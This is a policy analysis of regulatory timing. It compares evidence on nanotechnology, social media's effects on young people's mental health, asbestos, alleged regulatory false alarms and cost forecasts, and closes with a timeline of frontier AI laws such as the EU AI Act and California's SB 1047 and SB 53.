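The feared backlash did not come, and Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on the 2004 working group, gives its report some of the credit. He recalls in the same collection that campaigners were preparing for a fight like the one over GM crops. He thinks this fight could have seriously hindered nanotechnology without the report. Low public awareness is a simpler explanation, though his is plausible, because people rarely protest against something they haven't heard of. In the academies' survey only 29% of British people had heard of nanotechnology, and five years later Maynard wrote that public awareness was still low.

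Hilary Sutcliffe described two opposite complaints in *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late* (2014). Thousands of products containing nanomaterials were on sale, "probably very safely", before scientists had worked out how to measure the risks. Yet many people thought that too much precaution was making companies lose business. These complaints are compatible if they concern different products, but neither is tied to particular products.

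A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) wished campaigners had spent less time on the "ology" and more on finding out which things were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. The nanotube record fits his view quite well, since the law that finally came hardly depends on the idea of nanotechnology. The industry consultant Tim Harper makes the related point in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that the label faded while the useful parts turned into ordinary materials, tools and standards.

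But the broad category helped in finding the dangers. The 2004 working group noticed the resemblance to asbestos because the government had asked it to look across the whole field, and a regulator that waited for a list of suspect materials might have started later still. The next step, telling the materials apart, was the weak point. In 2009 Britain still had no research centre of the kind the academies had requested. Seaton was less troubled by this than Maynard was. He had thought the requested sum too large compared with the needs of research on pandemics or dementia, and he pointed out that scientists had begun a substantial research effort anyway, with almost no new government money.

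## When a technology becomes hard to change: social media

Britain asked for a study of nanotechnology's risks in 2003, before most of the products existed. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, and by 2012 it had a billion users. The laws that people now call too late came a decade or more later: the European Union's Digital Services Act in 2022, Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023 and Australia's minimum age of 16 in 2024.

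Anyone who calls these laws late is claiming that social media caused real harm, that an earlier rule could have prevented some of it, and that the platforms became harder to change while governments waited.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's gradual expansion. Until September 2006, the company opened its site to one group of colleges after another and checked email addresses to keep outsiders out. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected the opening dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched them to a national health survey with more than 430,000 student responses from 2000 to 2008. They then compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges whose access had stayed the same.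 Researchers can compare countries that adopt a rule at different dates in much the same way.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In a group of 100 students ranked from best to worst mental health, that would move a student from the middle to about 53rd place. The researchers estimated that the share of students with depression rose from 25% to 27%. The effect on mental health was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job.

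Facebook reached more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. The comparison between colleges can still be valid, because mental health had followed similar trends in the different groups of colleges before Facebook arrived. Students who had been exposed for longer were also worse off than others at the same college. Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was largest among students likely to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus, and students came to believe that their peers drank more.

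They also estimated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American students between 2000 and 2019. This figure is much less reliable than the others because it depends on the assumptions that students kept using Facebook as much as they did in 2005, that its effects never changed, and that those effects did not build up over time. The researchers' own results suggest that the effects did build up.

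Facebook in 2004 and 2005 also differed from later versions. It had no news feed, hardly anyone used it on a phone, and its users were adults or nearly so. Later versions might have done more harm because they held people's attention for longer, or less because users learned to cope. The college evidence cannot show which, and it is of little use for judging the effects on 13-year-olds.

This analysis bears on what officials could have known. Someone could have run a simpler version of it around 2009, but it did not appear until 2022. Parson argued that good evidence about social media could hardly exist before a great many people had joined, but by September 2005 there were already 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates at the first hundred colleges to get it. The health survey had collected all its responses by the spring of 2008.

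### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also look for harm by paying people to leave a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. Before the 2020 American election, they offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off for six weeks and the others $25 to stay off for one week. Because everyone had agreed to leave for a time, people in the six-week group had less reason to think the researchers expected them in particular to feel better.

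People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which could be due to chance given the number of outcomes the researchers tested. By comparison, the average psychological treatment improves such scores by 0.27. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the study, but independent academics had the final say over the analysis.

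Smaller trials have found larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten of them, with 1,491 participants in total, and estimated an improvement of 0.25 in depression symptoms. Participants usually know whether they have cut down, and many expect to feel better for it, so the larger experiments probably deserve more weight.

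None of these trials reproduces the effect of a law. Someone who leaves Instagram while every friend stays may miss invitations and gossip, but a law that removed everyone would not cause that problem, so the trials may understate what a law could achieve. But people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. A law that covered only one platform would probably lead to the same switching.

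### What the sceptics dispute

Sceptics mostly accept that some young people come to harm on social media. They doubt that social media explains the wider decline in adolescents' mental health, and they think the research is too poor to support sweeping rules.

A study in Greater Manchester is one of their best pieces of evidence. Its researchers followed more than 25,000 pupils from the age of 12 or 13 over three school years. They wrote in PsyPost's *new large study finds little evidence* that time on social media did not appear to cause later mental health problems. The pupils estimated their own hours online, which adolescents do badly. The study also tracked individual pupils over time, so it could hardly link social media to harm that affected a whole year group equally, including pupils who stayed off the platforms. The college study could detect that kind of harm because it compared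 whole institutions.

The international evidence is harder for critics of social media to explain. According to *happiness and social media* (2026), a summary of the World Happiness Report, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to that of adults in much of the world, though they use social media just as much. Something else must at least help determine whether a generation becomes unhappy.

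Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zach Rausch make the opposing case. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) presents seven lines of evidence, including surveys of young people and their teachers, company documents and experiments. Haidt and Rausch ask whether social media is a reasonably safe product for children and conclude that it is not. Their question puts the burden of proof on the platforms, while most of the sceptics put it on the critics.

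Official bodies are divided in the same way. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three American reports from 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence to call the platforms safe and wanted to limit children's access. The National Academies found too little evidence that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population, and warned against strict age limits. Both findings about the evidence can be true. The three reports shared less than 1% of their sources, which weakens confidence in all of them. A British government review, *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media*, rated only one of seven earlier reviews as high in quality.

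An average effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation is small for one person. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) summarises an argument by the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, that such an effect could still add up to substantial harm across millions or billions of young people. That is a good reason to consider a rule that places little burden on users, but a much weaker reason for a burdensome one, since the burden also adds up across all those users.

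### Why users stay on platforms they would rather lose

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure part of social media's entrenchment. In 2023 the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that much or less.

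| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student leaves after the other participants at the university have been asked to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On average, students wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own, but they would pay to be rid of it if everyone else left too. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product mainly because others do and would prefer that it did not exist. Trapped users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. The researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people do not use to keep up with their friends, and students wanted to keep those.

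The results are limited because only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of social media. The answers also depend on the question. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week campus-wide break, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok.

The experiment also measured entrenchment at a single moment, so it does not show that the trap tightened over the years. The evidence for that is the model in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) and the drop from $55 to $39, which suggests that a platform is easier to leave when fewer friends use it. In the model, early users join because they enjoy the product, and trapped users join later, when staying away has become harder. The researchers therefore expect the share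 of trapped users to rise as a platform grows. A regulator who surveyed Facebook's users in 2005 would therefore have found most of them satisfied.

This kind of trap makes it hard for one person to leave, but a law can move everybody at once. The trap may even create demand for such a law. Separate political obstacles did grow, however, and agreement had been easiest when few people saw any need for a law. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2015 more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies were good for the country. After the 2016 election, the parties came to distrust the platforms for opposite reasons.

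The design of social media platforms is much easier to change than their place in people's lives. Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006, and since 2020 Meta has shown users less politics. Users should therefore resist a rule about design, such as a limit on features that play on the fear of missing out, less than a rule that takes away their accounts.

### Two laws that came before Facebook

Before any of today's large social media platforms existed, Congress passed two laws that still shape the industry. The complaint that governments left social media alone until too late is therefore not quite right for the United States.

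Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. The year before, a New York court had held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy removed some other posts and so behaved like a publisher. Under that reasoning, a service that removed nothing might have been safer in court. Section 230 ended this incentive by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and by protecting services from liability for removing material in good faith.

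Supporters of light regulation credit Section 230 with the growth of the American internet, because it let small websites host comments without checking each one. Critics say it was written for message boards and later protected companies whose software chooses what billions of people see. Both sides treat it as an early rule that mattered a great deal. It has also proved hard to change. Democrats mostly want to narrow the protection so that platforms remove more harmful material, while many Republicans want to narrow it so that platforms remove less.

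It is hard to say how much of social media's harm Section 230 caused. In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) warns against giving AI companies a similar shield. But he concedes that social media's problems appeared worldwide, including where no such law applied, and that officials might not have foreseen them all. These points weaken the case against Section 230 but do not disprove it, because most of the large platforms were American companies that built their products under American law.

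The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children and sites whose operators actually know a user is that young. Facebook and its rivals responded by banning children under 13 and asking new users for a date of birth, which a child could easily fake. In a 2011 survey by the researcher danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of the parents of American 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account.

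People who favour early rules can point out that Congress agreed on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act quickly and that regulators still use it, as when the Federal Trade Commission obtained $170 million from Google over YouTube in 2019. People who distrust early rules can reply that the law led children to lie about their age and gave companies a reason not to find out how old they really were. It also fixed 13 as the usual age for joining a platform, a number that came out of a political bargain over privacy and had little to do with mental health.

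### Whether an earlier rule would have helped

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejects the idea that early regulation would have produced a better online world. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* gives three reasons. First, people disagree about what a better internet would be, with some wanting platforms to remove more content and others less. Second, people who share a goal still disagree about how to reach it, as shown by Congress's failure for years to pass a national privacy law. Third, rules often have unintended consequences. ITIF argues that legislators who cannot agree now could hardly have agreed twenty years ago, when they knew less.

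Gridlock is a good answer to someone who says only that governments should have "done something" sooner. It is a weaker answer to someone who says a particular rule should have come sooner. Gridlock explains why a privacy law did not pass, but it is not evidence that the law would have worked badly, and ITIF thinks Congress should have passed one years ago. Congress was also able to agree on the 1996 and 1998 laws.

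Whether regulating earlier would have helped depends on the rule. A higher minimum age in 2006 would probably have failed as the existing limit of 13 did, because platforms had no reliable way to check ages and little reason to try. Legislators would have had to foresee features such as the endless feed in order to ban them.

Requiring platforms to let independent researchers study their data is more promising. It doesn't depend on agreement about what a good internet looks like, and it would have begun to give legislators the knowledge that ITIF says they lacked. The Digital Services Act now requires this of the largest platforms. If an American law had done so in 2008, the college findings might have come a decade or more earlier, though Congress might still not have acted on a small average effect.

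Companies had relevant information before the public did. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research from 2019 in which Instagram's staff had written that the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. If the first credible public warning came in 2021, the EU adopted its law a year later and Australia three years later, which is not especially slow. If it came in 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge's book popularized the idea of a link between smartphones and teenage depression, the delays are five and seven years. But Twenge's evidence was mainly that the two trends had risen together, which is much weaker than the evidence that came later.

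### Late rules in Europe and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that children use to protect them from material such as content encouraging suicide. No published evaluation yet appears to isolate either law's effect on young people's mental health.

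Australia's rule is easier to study because it took effect for everyone on the same day, 10 December 2025. It requires platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can face heavy fines, but children and parents cannot.

Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has changed little so far. A team led from the University of Newcastle in New South Wales surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or the accounts of friends and relatives. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026), the country's online safety regulator found a similar figure in its own study and blamed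 companies for weak age checks. The regulator also found that parents now knew less about what their children did online.

Matters had not improved by July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or opened at least one, and only 60 had been asked to prove their age. Their daily use was about the same as that of a similar group in February 2024. The three separate surveys have small samples and rely on teenagers' own reports, but they point the same way.

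Platforms did remove accounts. Meta alone says it has removed more than 1.5 million that it judged to belong to under-16s, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026). In the Newcastle survey, daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the rule does not cover. This is a faint sign of an effect, but the older group is an imperfect comparison because teenagers tend to use social media more as they grow up.

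Weak age checks are a likelier explanation for these results than Australia having acted after the platforms became too entrenched. The American experience suggests this, since children there were evading the age limit of 13 when Facebook was still young. Acting earlier would not have fixed the weak checks.

Weak age checks may also leave the trap in place. The students in the American experiment wanted a platform gone for everyone, but they wanted $55 to quit while others stayed. An Australian 14-year-old who obeys the law while four out of five classmates ignore it is closer to the position of a student who quits alone.

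The surveys cannot yet show whether the law helps mental health. If 15% of under-16s had left social media and each had gained as much as the American students lost when Facebook arrived, the average gain across the age group would be about 0.013 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of a few hundred people to detect. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compares the law to minimum drinking ages. Many teenagers break those too, but a legal age may still change what parents allow and children expect. If so, the effect should be largest among children who were under 10 when the law began, and researchers will have to wait several years to see it.

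### American juries

In the United States, courts have moved faster than Congress. Families of young users sued the platforms over their design, such as endless scrolling and weak parental controls, rather than over users' posts. In 2023 a federal judge and a state judge in California each let some of these claims go ahead despite Section 230. WellBeing International reports that a jury has since found Meta and Google liable for harming young people's mental health.

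The verdict supports Dickinson's argument that general law can deal with new technology without special statutes, though it came more than a decade after Instagram's launch. It also came in a field where Parson would expect lawsuits to struggle because the harm is diffuse. The verdict adds less evidence of harm than the experiments do, because a civil jury needs to find only that the claim is more likely true than not, and because jurors already know the injury happened, as the students did in the flood trial.

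Lawsuits are more useful for showing what companies knew and when, because they can force a company to hand over internal research that legislators never saw. If those files show that Meta's staff had good evidence of harm well before 2019, they will strengthen the case that the company acted too late, but not the case that Congress did, unless someone had passed the evidence on to legislators.

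## Missed warnings and false alarms in the wider record

Finding out whether governments usually regulate too late or too early requires counting two kinds of mistake across many cases, because a few famous disputes, such as those over social media and GM crops, cannot show what is usual. A regulatory false negative, or missed warning, is a real danger that governments left unregulated despite credible warnings. A regulatory false positive, or false alarm, is a rule against a danger that later evidence shows did not exist. Researchers have collected examples of both, but nobody seems to have counted them in a way that allows a fair comparison.

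### The "Late lessons" project

The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers the history of 14 hazards, including asbestos, mad cow disease and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The editors picked well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. Each author had to say when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what lessons follow.

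The editors wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times", without "the luxury of hindsight". This is the ex ante standard, but they had already used hindsight to choose the cases. For example, they could recognise asbestos as a missed warning only because they knew how many people it had killed.

Many contributors had taken part in the events they wrote about. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had worked for years in the American government to reduce workers' exposure to it. The editors disclosed this. Such contributors know the evidence unusually well, but the early warnings are also likely to look clearest to them in retrospect.

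The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that in many of the 14 cases, years or decades passed between the first warning and effective action, and in some, more than a century. The agency found the question about costs and benefits the hardest to answer, and it concedes in its conclusions that nobody could have foreseen some of the harm.

The editors wanted to include false alarms and asked industry representatives for examples. The representatives recommended an American book with about 25 cases, but when the editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, the representatives decided the cases were not robust enough.

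The editors chose topics for the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) with help from an advisory board and scientists who specialise in environmental and occupational health. The section on health hazards has nine chapters on missed warnings, such as lead in petrol and tobacco smoke, and one on false alarms. Because the editors chose the topics, that ratio doesn't measure how often governments make each mistake.

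### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is the project's clearest example of delay. The dates below come from Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the first volume.

| Date | What people learned | What British authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs | Took no action |
| 1906 | A London doctor told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker with lung disease | Left asbestos off the list of industrial diseases |
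| 1930 | A government study found lung scarring in 66% of workers with at least 20 years' service | Required dust control in parts of manufacturing from 1931 |
| 1955 | Richard Doll found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer in long-serving workers | Made no major change to the rules until 1969 |
| 1960–1964 | Researchers linked asbestos to mesothelioma, sometimes after only months of exposure | Set a new dust limit in 1969 that ignored cancer |
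| 1986 | The World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that all three main types cause cancer | Tightened the rules in 1987 and 1989, and adopted a full ban in 1998 |

Deane's report looks damning now, but she named asbestos as one of four dusty trades that had drawn attention that year, and a fair judgement depends on how the warnings about the other three turned out. Insurers' decisions are better evidence of what people could have known, because insurers had money at stake and knew nothing of the cancers to come. By 1918, companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

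The 1906 inquiry missed a chance to learn more when nobody checked a patient's claim, repeated by his doctor, Montague Murray, that nine other men from the same workroom had all died at about the age of thirty. Murray also told the inquiry that the disease was less likely to occur now that factories took more care over dust. Gee and Greenberg found people making this argument throughout the history of asbestos. The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and dust levels were generally falling, so at any date people could dismiss new cases as the result of old conditions.

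The 1931 asbestos rules were weak as well as late. They did not cover people who worked with asbestos products, such as insulation workers, who faced greater risks than factory workers. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Introducing the same rules earlier would probably have achieved little, as with the first steamboat act.

One estimate for the Netherlands suggests that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of asbestos disease expected between 1969 and 2030. The figure comes from a study for Greenpeace, so it deserves some caution. A ban in 1965 would have been controversial. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* said it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw such a valuable material in all circumstances. The case for banning only asbestos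 insulation was stronger, since many American oil refineries had already used mineral wool instead.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature for cases that someone had called a false alarm or over-regulation, interviewed experts, and ended up with 88 cases. Most came from a few books, several of them by critics of environmental regulation.

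A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted against the suspected danger, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that danger. The researchers relied first on international scientific panels, then on national agencies, and then on journal articles. If the experts disagreed, the researchers usually did not count the case as a false alarm.

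Hansen and Tickner, who retold the study in the 2013 volume, list the category of every case. Adding them up gives these totals.

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The danger existed | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but no government acted on it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
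| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one harm and ignored another | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which may form carcinogens but prevent botulism in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | A government acted, and the danger was absent | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms was the American swine flu vaccination of 1976. Another concerned southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that had badly damaged the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and decided on extra planting in 1971. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

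The third was the artificial sweetener saccharin. After researchers found that it caused bladder cancer in rats, the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not apply to people, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2000.

The fourth was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects with radiation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew the approval in 1968, after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring in animals fed irradiated food. The FDA then approved almost no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981, a World Health Organization review concluded that food irradiated up to a set dose was safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner call irradiation a false alarm only for consumers, because they could not rule out risks to the workers who run the equipment.

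Hansen and Tickner think most of the four decisions were reasonable when officials made them. Nobody in 1977 could have known that saccharin would cause bladder cancer only in rats. They also suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, as happened with swine flu and the maize blight, which ended within about a year. But the saccharin label lasted 23 years. Only food irradiation closely fits the usual complaint about early regulation, that a government holds back a useful new technology. Swine flu and the blight were natural threats, and the saccharin label did not take saccharin off the market.

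### How the share of false alarms changes

Four out of 88 is 4.5%, but the share depends heavily on how one treats the 32 open cases.

| Way of counting | False alarms | Total cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Leave out the open cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Leave out the open cases and the unregulated alarms | 4 | 45 | 9% |
| Compare only the false alarms and the real risks | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
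| Assume that a quarter of the open cases are false alarms | 12 | 88 | 14% |
| Assume that half of them are | 20 | 88 | 23% |
| Assume that all of them are | 36 | 88 | 41% |

The last row is unrealistically high. The open cases include the link between mad cow disease and its human form, which scientists now widely accept. They also include some scares that probably led to no regulation, such as the idea that living near busy streets gives children cancer. The first row is probably too low, because it counts every unresolved accusation as failed.

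GM organisms are also among the open cases. If the only question is whether GM food makes people ill, the National Academies' 2016 review is a good reason to move them to the false alarms. If herbicide-resistant weeds also count, GM organisms belong under "too narrow a definition of risk". The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained on the Cambridge Network website that classing GM crops as an open case looked like activism and that the 67% test was a subjective judgement. The group wrongly said that the MMR vaccine was also classed as an open case. Hansen and Tickner list it as an unregulated alarm and say that large studies found no link to autism.

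Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, challenges the study's classification of 28 risks as real. Cox argues that the criteria allowed the researchers to call a risk real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, they sometimes treated a deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, or a statistical association as proof of cause. For dioxin, they counted an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real. Cox says researchers using such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

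The study's design partly supports this objection, since it required 67% confidence to declare a danger absent but set no matching figure for declaring one real. But an unproven risk is not necessarily absent, so most of the cases Cox doubts would become open cases. If half of the 28 did, there would be 46 open cases. False alarms would then make up 9.5% of the cases excluding the open ones, or 57% of all cases if every open case were a false alarm. Cox's objection therefore makes the true share more uncertain without showing that it is high.

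Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare. They also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". The study cannot support that comparison, because nobody collected 88 alleged missed warnings and tested them as strictly. It does show that critics of regulation have often called something a false alarm without good evidence. The study also leaves out the common complaint that a rule was too strict for a real but small danger. Acid rain, for example, counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, but that damage does not settle whether the controls were worth their cost.

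### Why both kinds of mistake are hard to count

People remember disasters, and historians can trace the warnings that came before them. They rarely write about warnings that officials ignored and that turned out to be wrong. People also rarely notice benefits they never received. A rule that keeps a product off the market prevents researchers from learning whether people could have used it safely, so a false alarm can go undetected. Saccharin and irradiation met the 67% test partly because scientists kept studying them. Hansen and Tickner note that both are often described as among the most tested hazards ever.

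Suppose experts issue 100 credible warnings, of which 20 are sound. Governments act on 40, of which 8 are sound and 32 mistaken, and ignore the other 60, of which 12 are sound. Suppose also that 24 of the 32 needless rules block the product so completely that nobody ever gathers good evidence of its safety. A careful historian would find 12 missed warnings but only 8 of the 32 false alarms, and would wrongly conclude that governments usually err by acting too late. Missed warnings can go uncounted too. If a hazard slightly raises the rate of a common disease, nobody may ever connect the two.

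Starting from a list made before the outcomes were clear avoids part of this problem. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine Resources, describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took this approach. Mazur took 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in a 1977 book, and judged them with about 30 more years of evidence. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were not.

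That is far more than 4.5%, but Mazur counted mistaken warnings whether or not a government had acted on them, so the two figures measure different things. His list also leaves out warnings that never became public controversies. He found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often right than those from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage made no difference to how often warnings were right. Regulators can consider a warning's source at the time, though it is an unreliable guide in single cases. For example, Rachel Carson was writing as a journalist when she warned about the pesticide DDT.

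Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled 2,878 risks from published lists, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant average difference over the period, and only a modest shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990.

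The political scientist David Vogel studied prominent cases and concluded that Europe replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reply that only 5% of the random sample followed that pattern, and that in about a third of the cases the two had been equally strict throughout. They attribute the disagreement mainly to how each side chose its cases, and say people then accept the simpler account because it fits what they already believe.

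This sample measures which side was stricter, not whether either was right, so it can't show whether regulation tends to come early or late. Compiling the list took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year, and sorting and scoring it took two more people another year. A proper count of early and late regulation would be harder, because someone would also have to date the first credible warning for each risk and establish whether the danger was real.

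### Predicted and actual costs of rules

People who say a rule came too early often rely on a forecast of its cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared such forecasts with later assessments for 25 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. A policy brief by the Smart Prosperity Institute (2018), a Canadian research group, also finds that people tend to overestimate the cost of environmental rules.

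One reason rules cost less than expected is that firms find cheaper ways to comply, which are hard to predict. The 1967 *Lancet* article called asbestos often irreplaceable, but substitutes for most of its uses were available by the 1970s. Another reason, which Harrington and colleagues found for many rules, is that they reduced emissions by less than expected, so their benefits were probably overestimated too.

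The surveys can also exaggerate the bias, because a few unexpectedly expensive rules can offset many that cost less than predicted. If a regulator predicts a cost of 100 for each of three rules, and the actual costs are 60, 60 and 180, it has overestimated two of the three, but its average prediction is exactly right. Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost has a similar flaw. If two rules with a predicted cost of 100 each actually cost 50 and 150, the ratios are 2 and 0.67. Their average of 1.33 suggests that the forecasts were a third too high, although the total was correct.

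Where a forecast of a rule's cost really was too high, correcting it can change the verdict about timing. If the rule in the earlier 20-year example cost half as much, the chance of danger needed to justify acting early would fall from about 6% to 3% with repeal, and from about 20% to 10% without it.

The correction applies only to the direct costs of compliance, such as buying filters or changing a factory process. The greatest loss from an early rule may be a product that nobody develops, which an assessment of what firms spent does not include. The evidence is a good reason to doubt predictions of ruinous compliance costs, but it is much less useful in a case like Golden Rice, where the dispute is about how many people would have benefited and how soon.

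## Whether frontier AI rules came early or late

Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are too new for anyone to have counted them among the missed warnings or the false alarms, but people already dispute their timing. The sharpest dispute is about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and two years later he asked officials how to bring parts of it back.

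### The record to December 2026

| Date | What happened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the AI Act, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT | Replaced by the final text of 2024 |
| July 2024 | The EU published the AI Act, with an added chapter on general-purpose models | Duties for those models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
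| September 2024 | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | Never became law |
| September 2025 | Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signed the RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| July 2026 | The EU amended the AI Act | Duties for "high-risk" systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| September 2026 | Six companies signed a safety accord with the White House | Voluntary, with deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |

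The EU began first and had to change its plan while drafting the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT had no single use, so the Parliament and the Council of member states added rules for the models behind such products. The strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn.

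EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI because the technical standards that companies would follow were late. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard in October 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and policing now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The amendment left the duties for frontier models in place.

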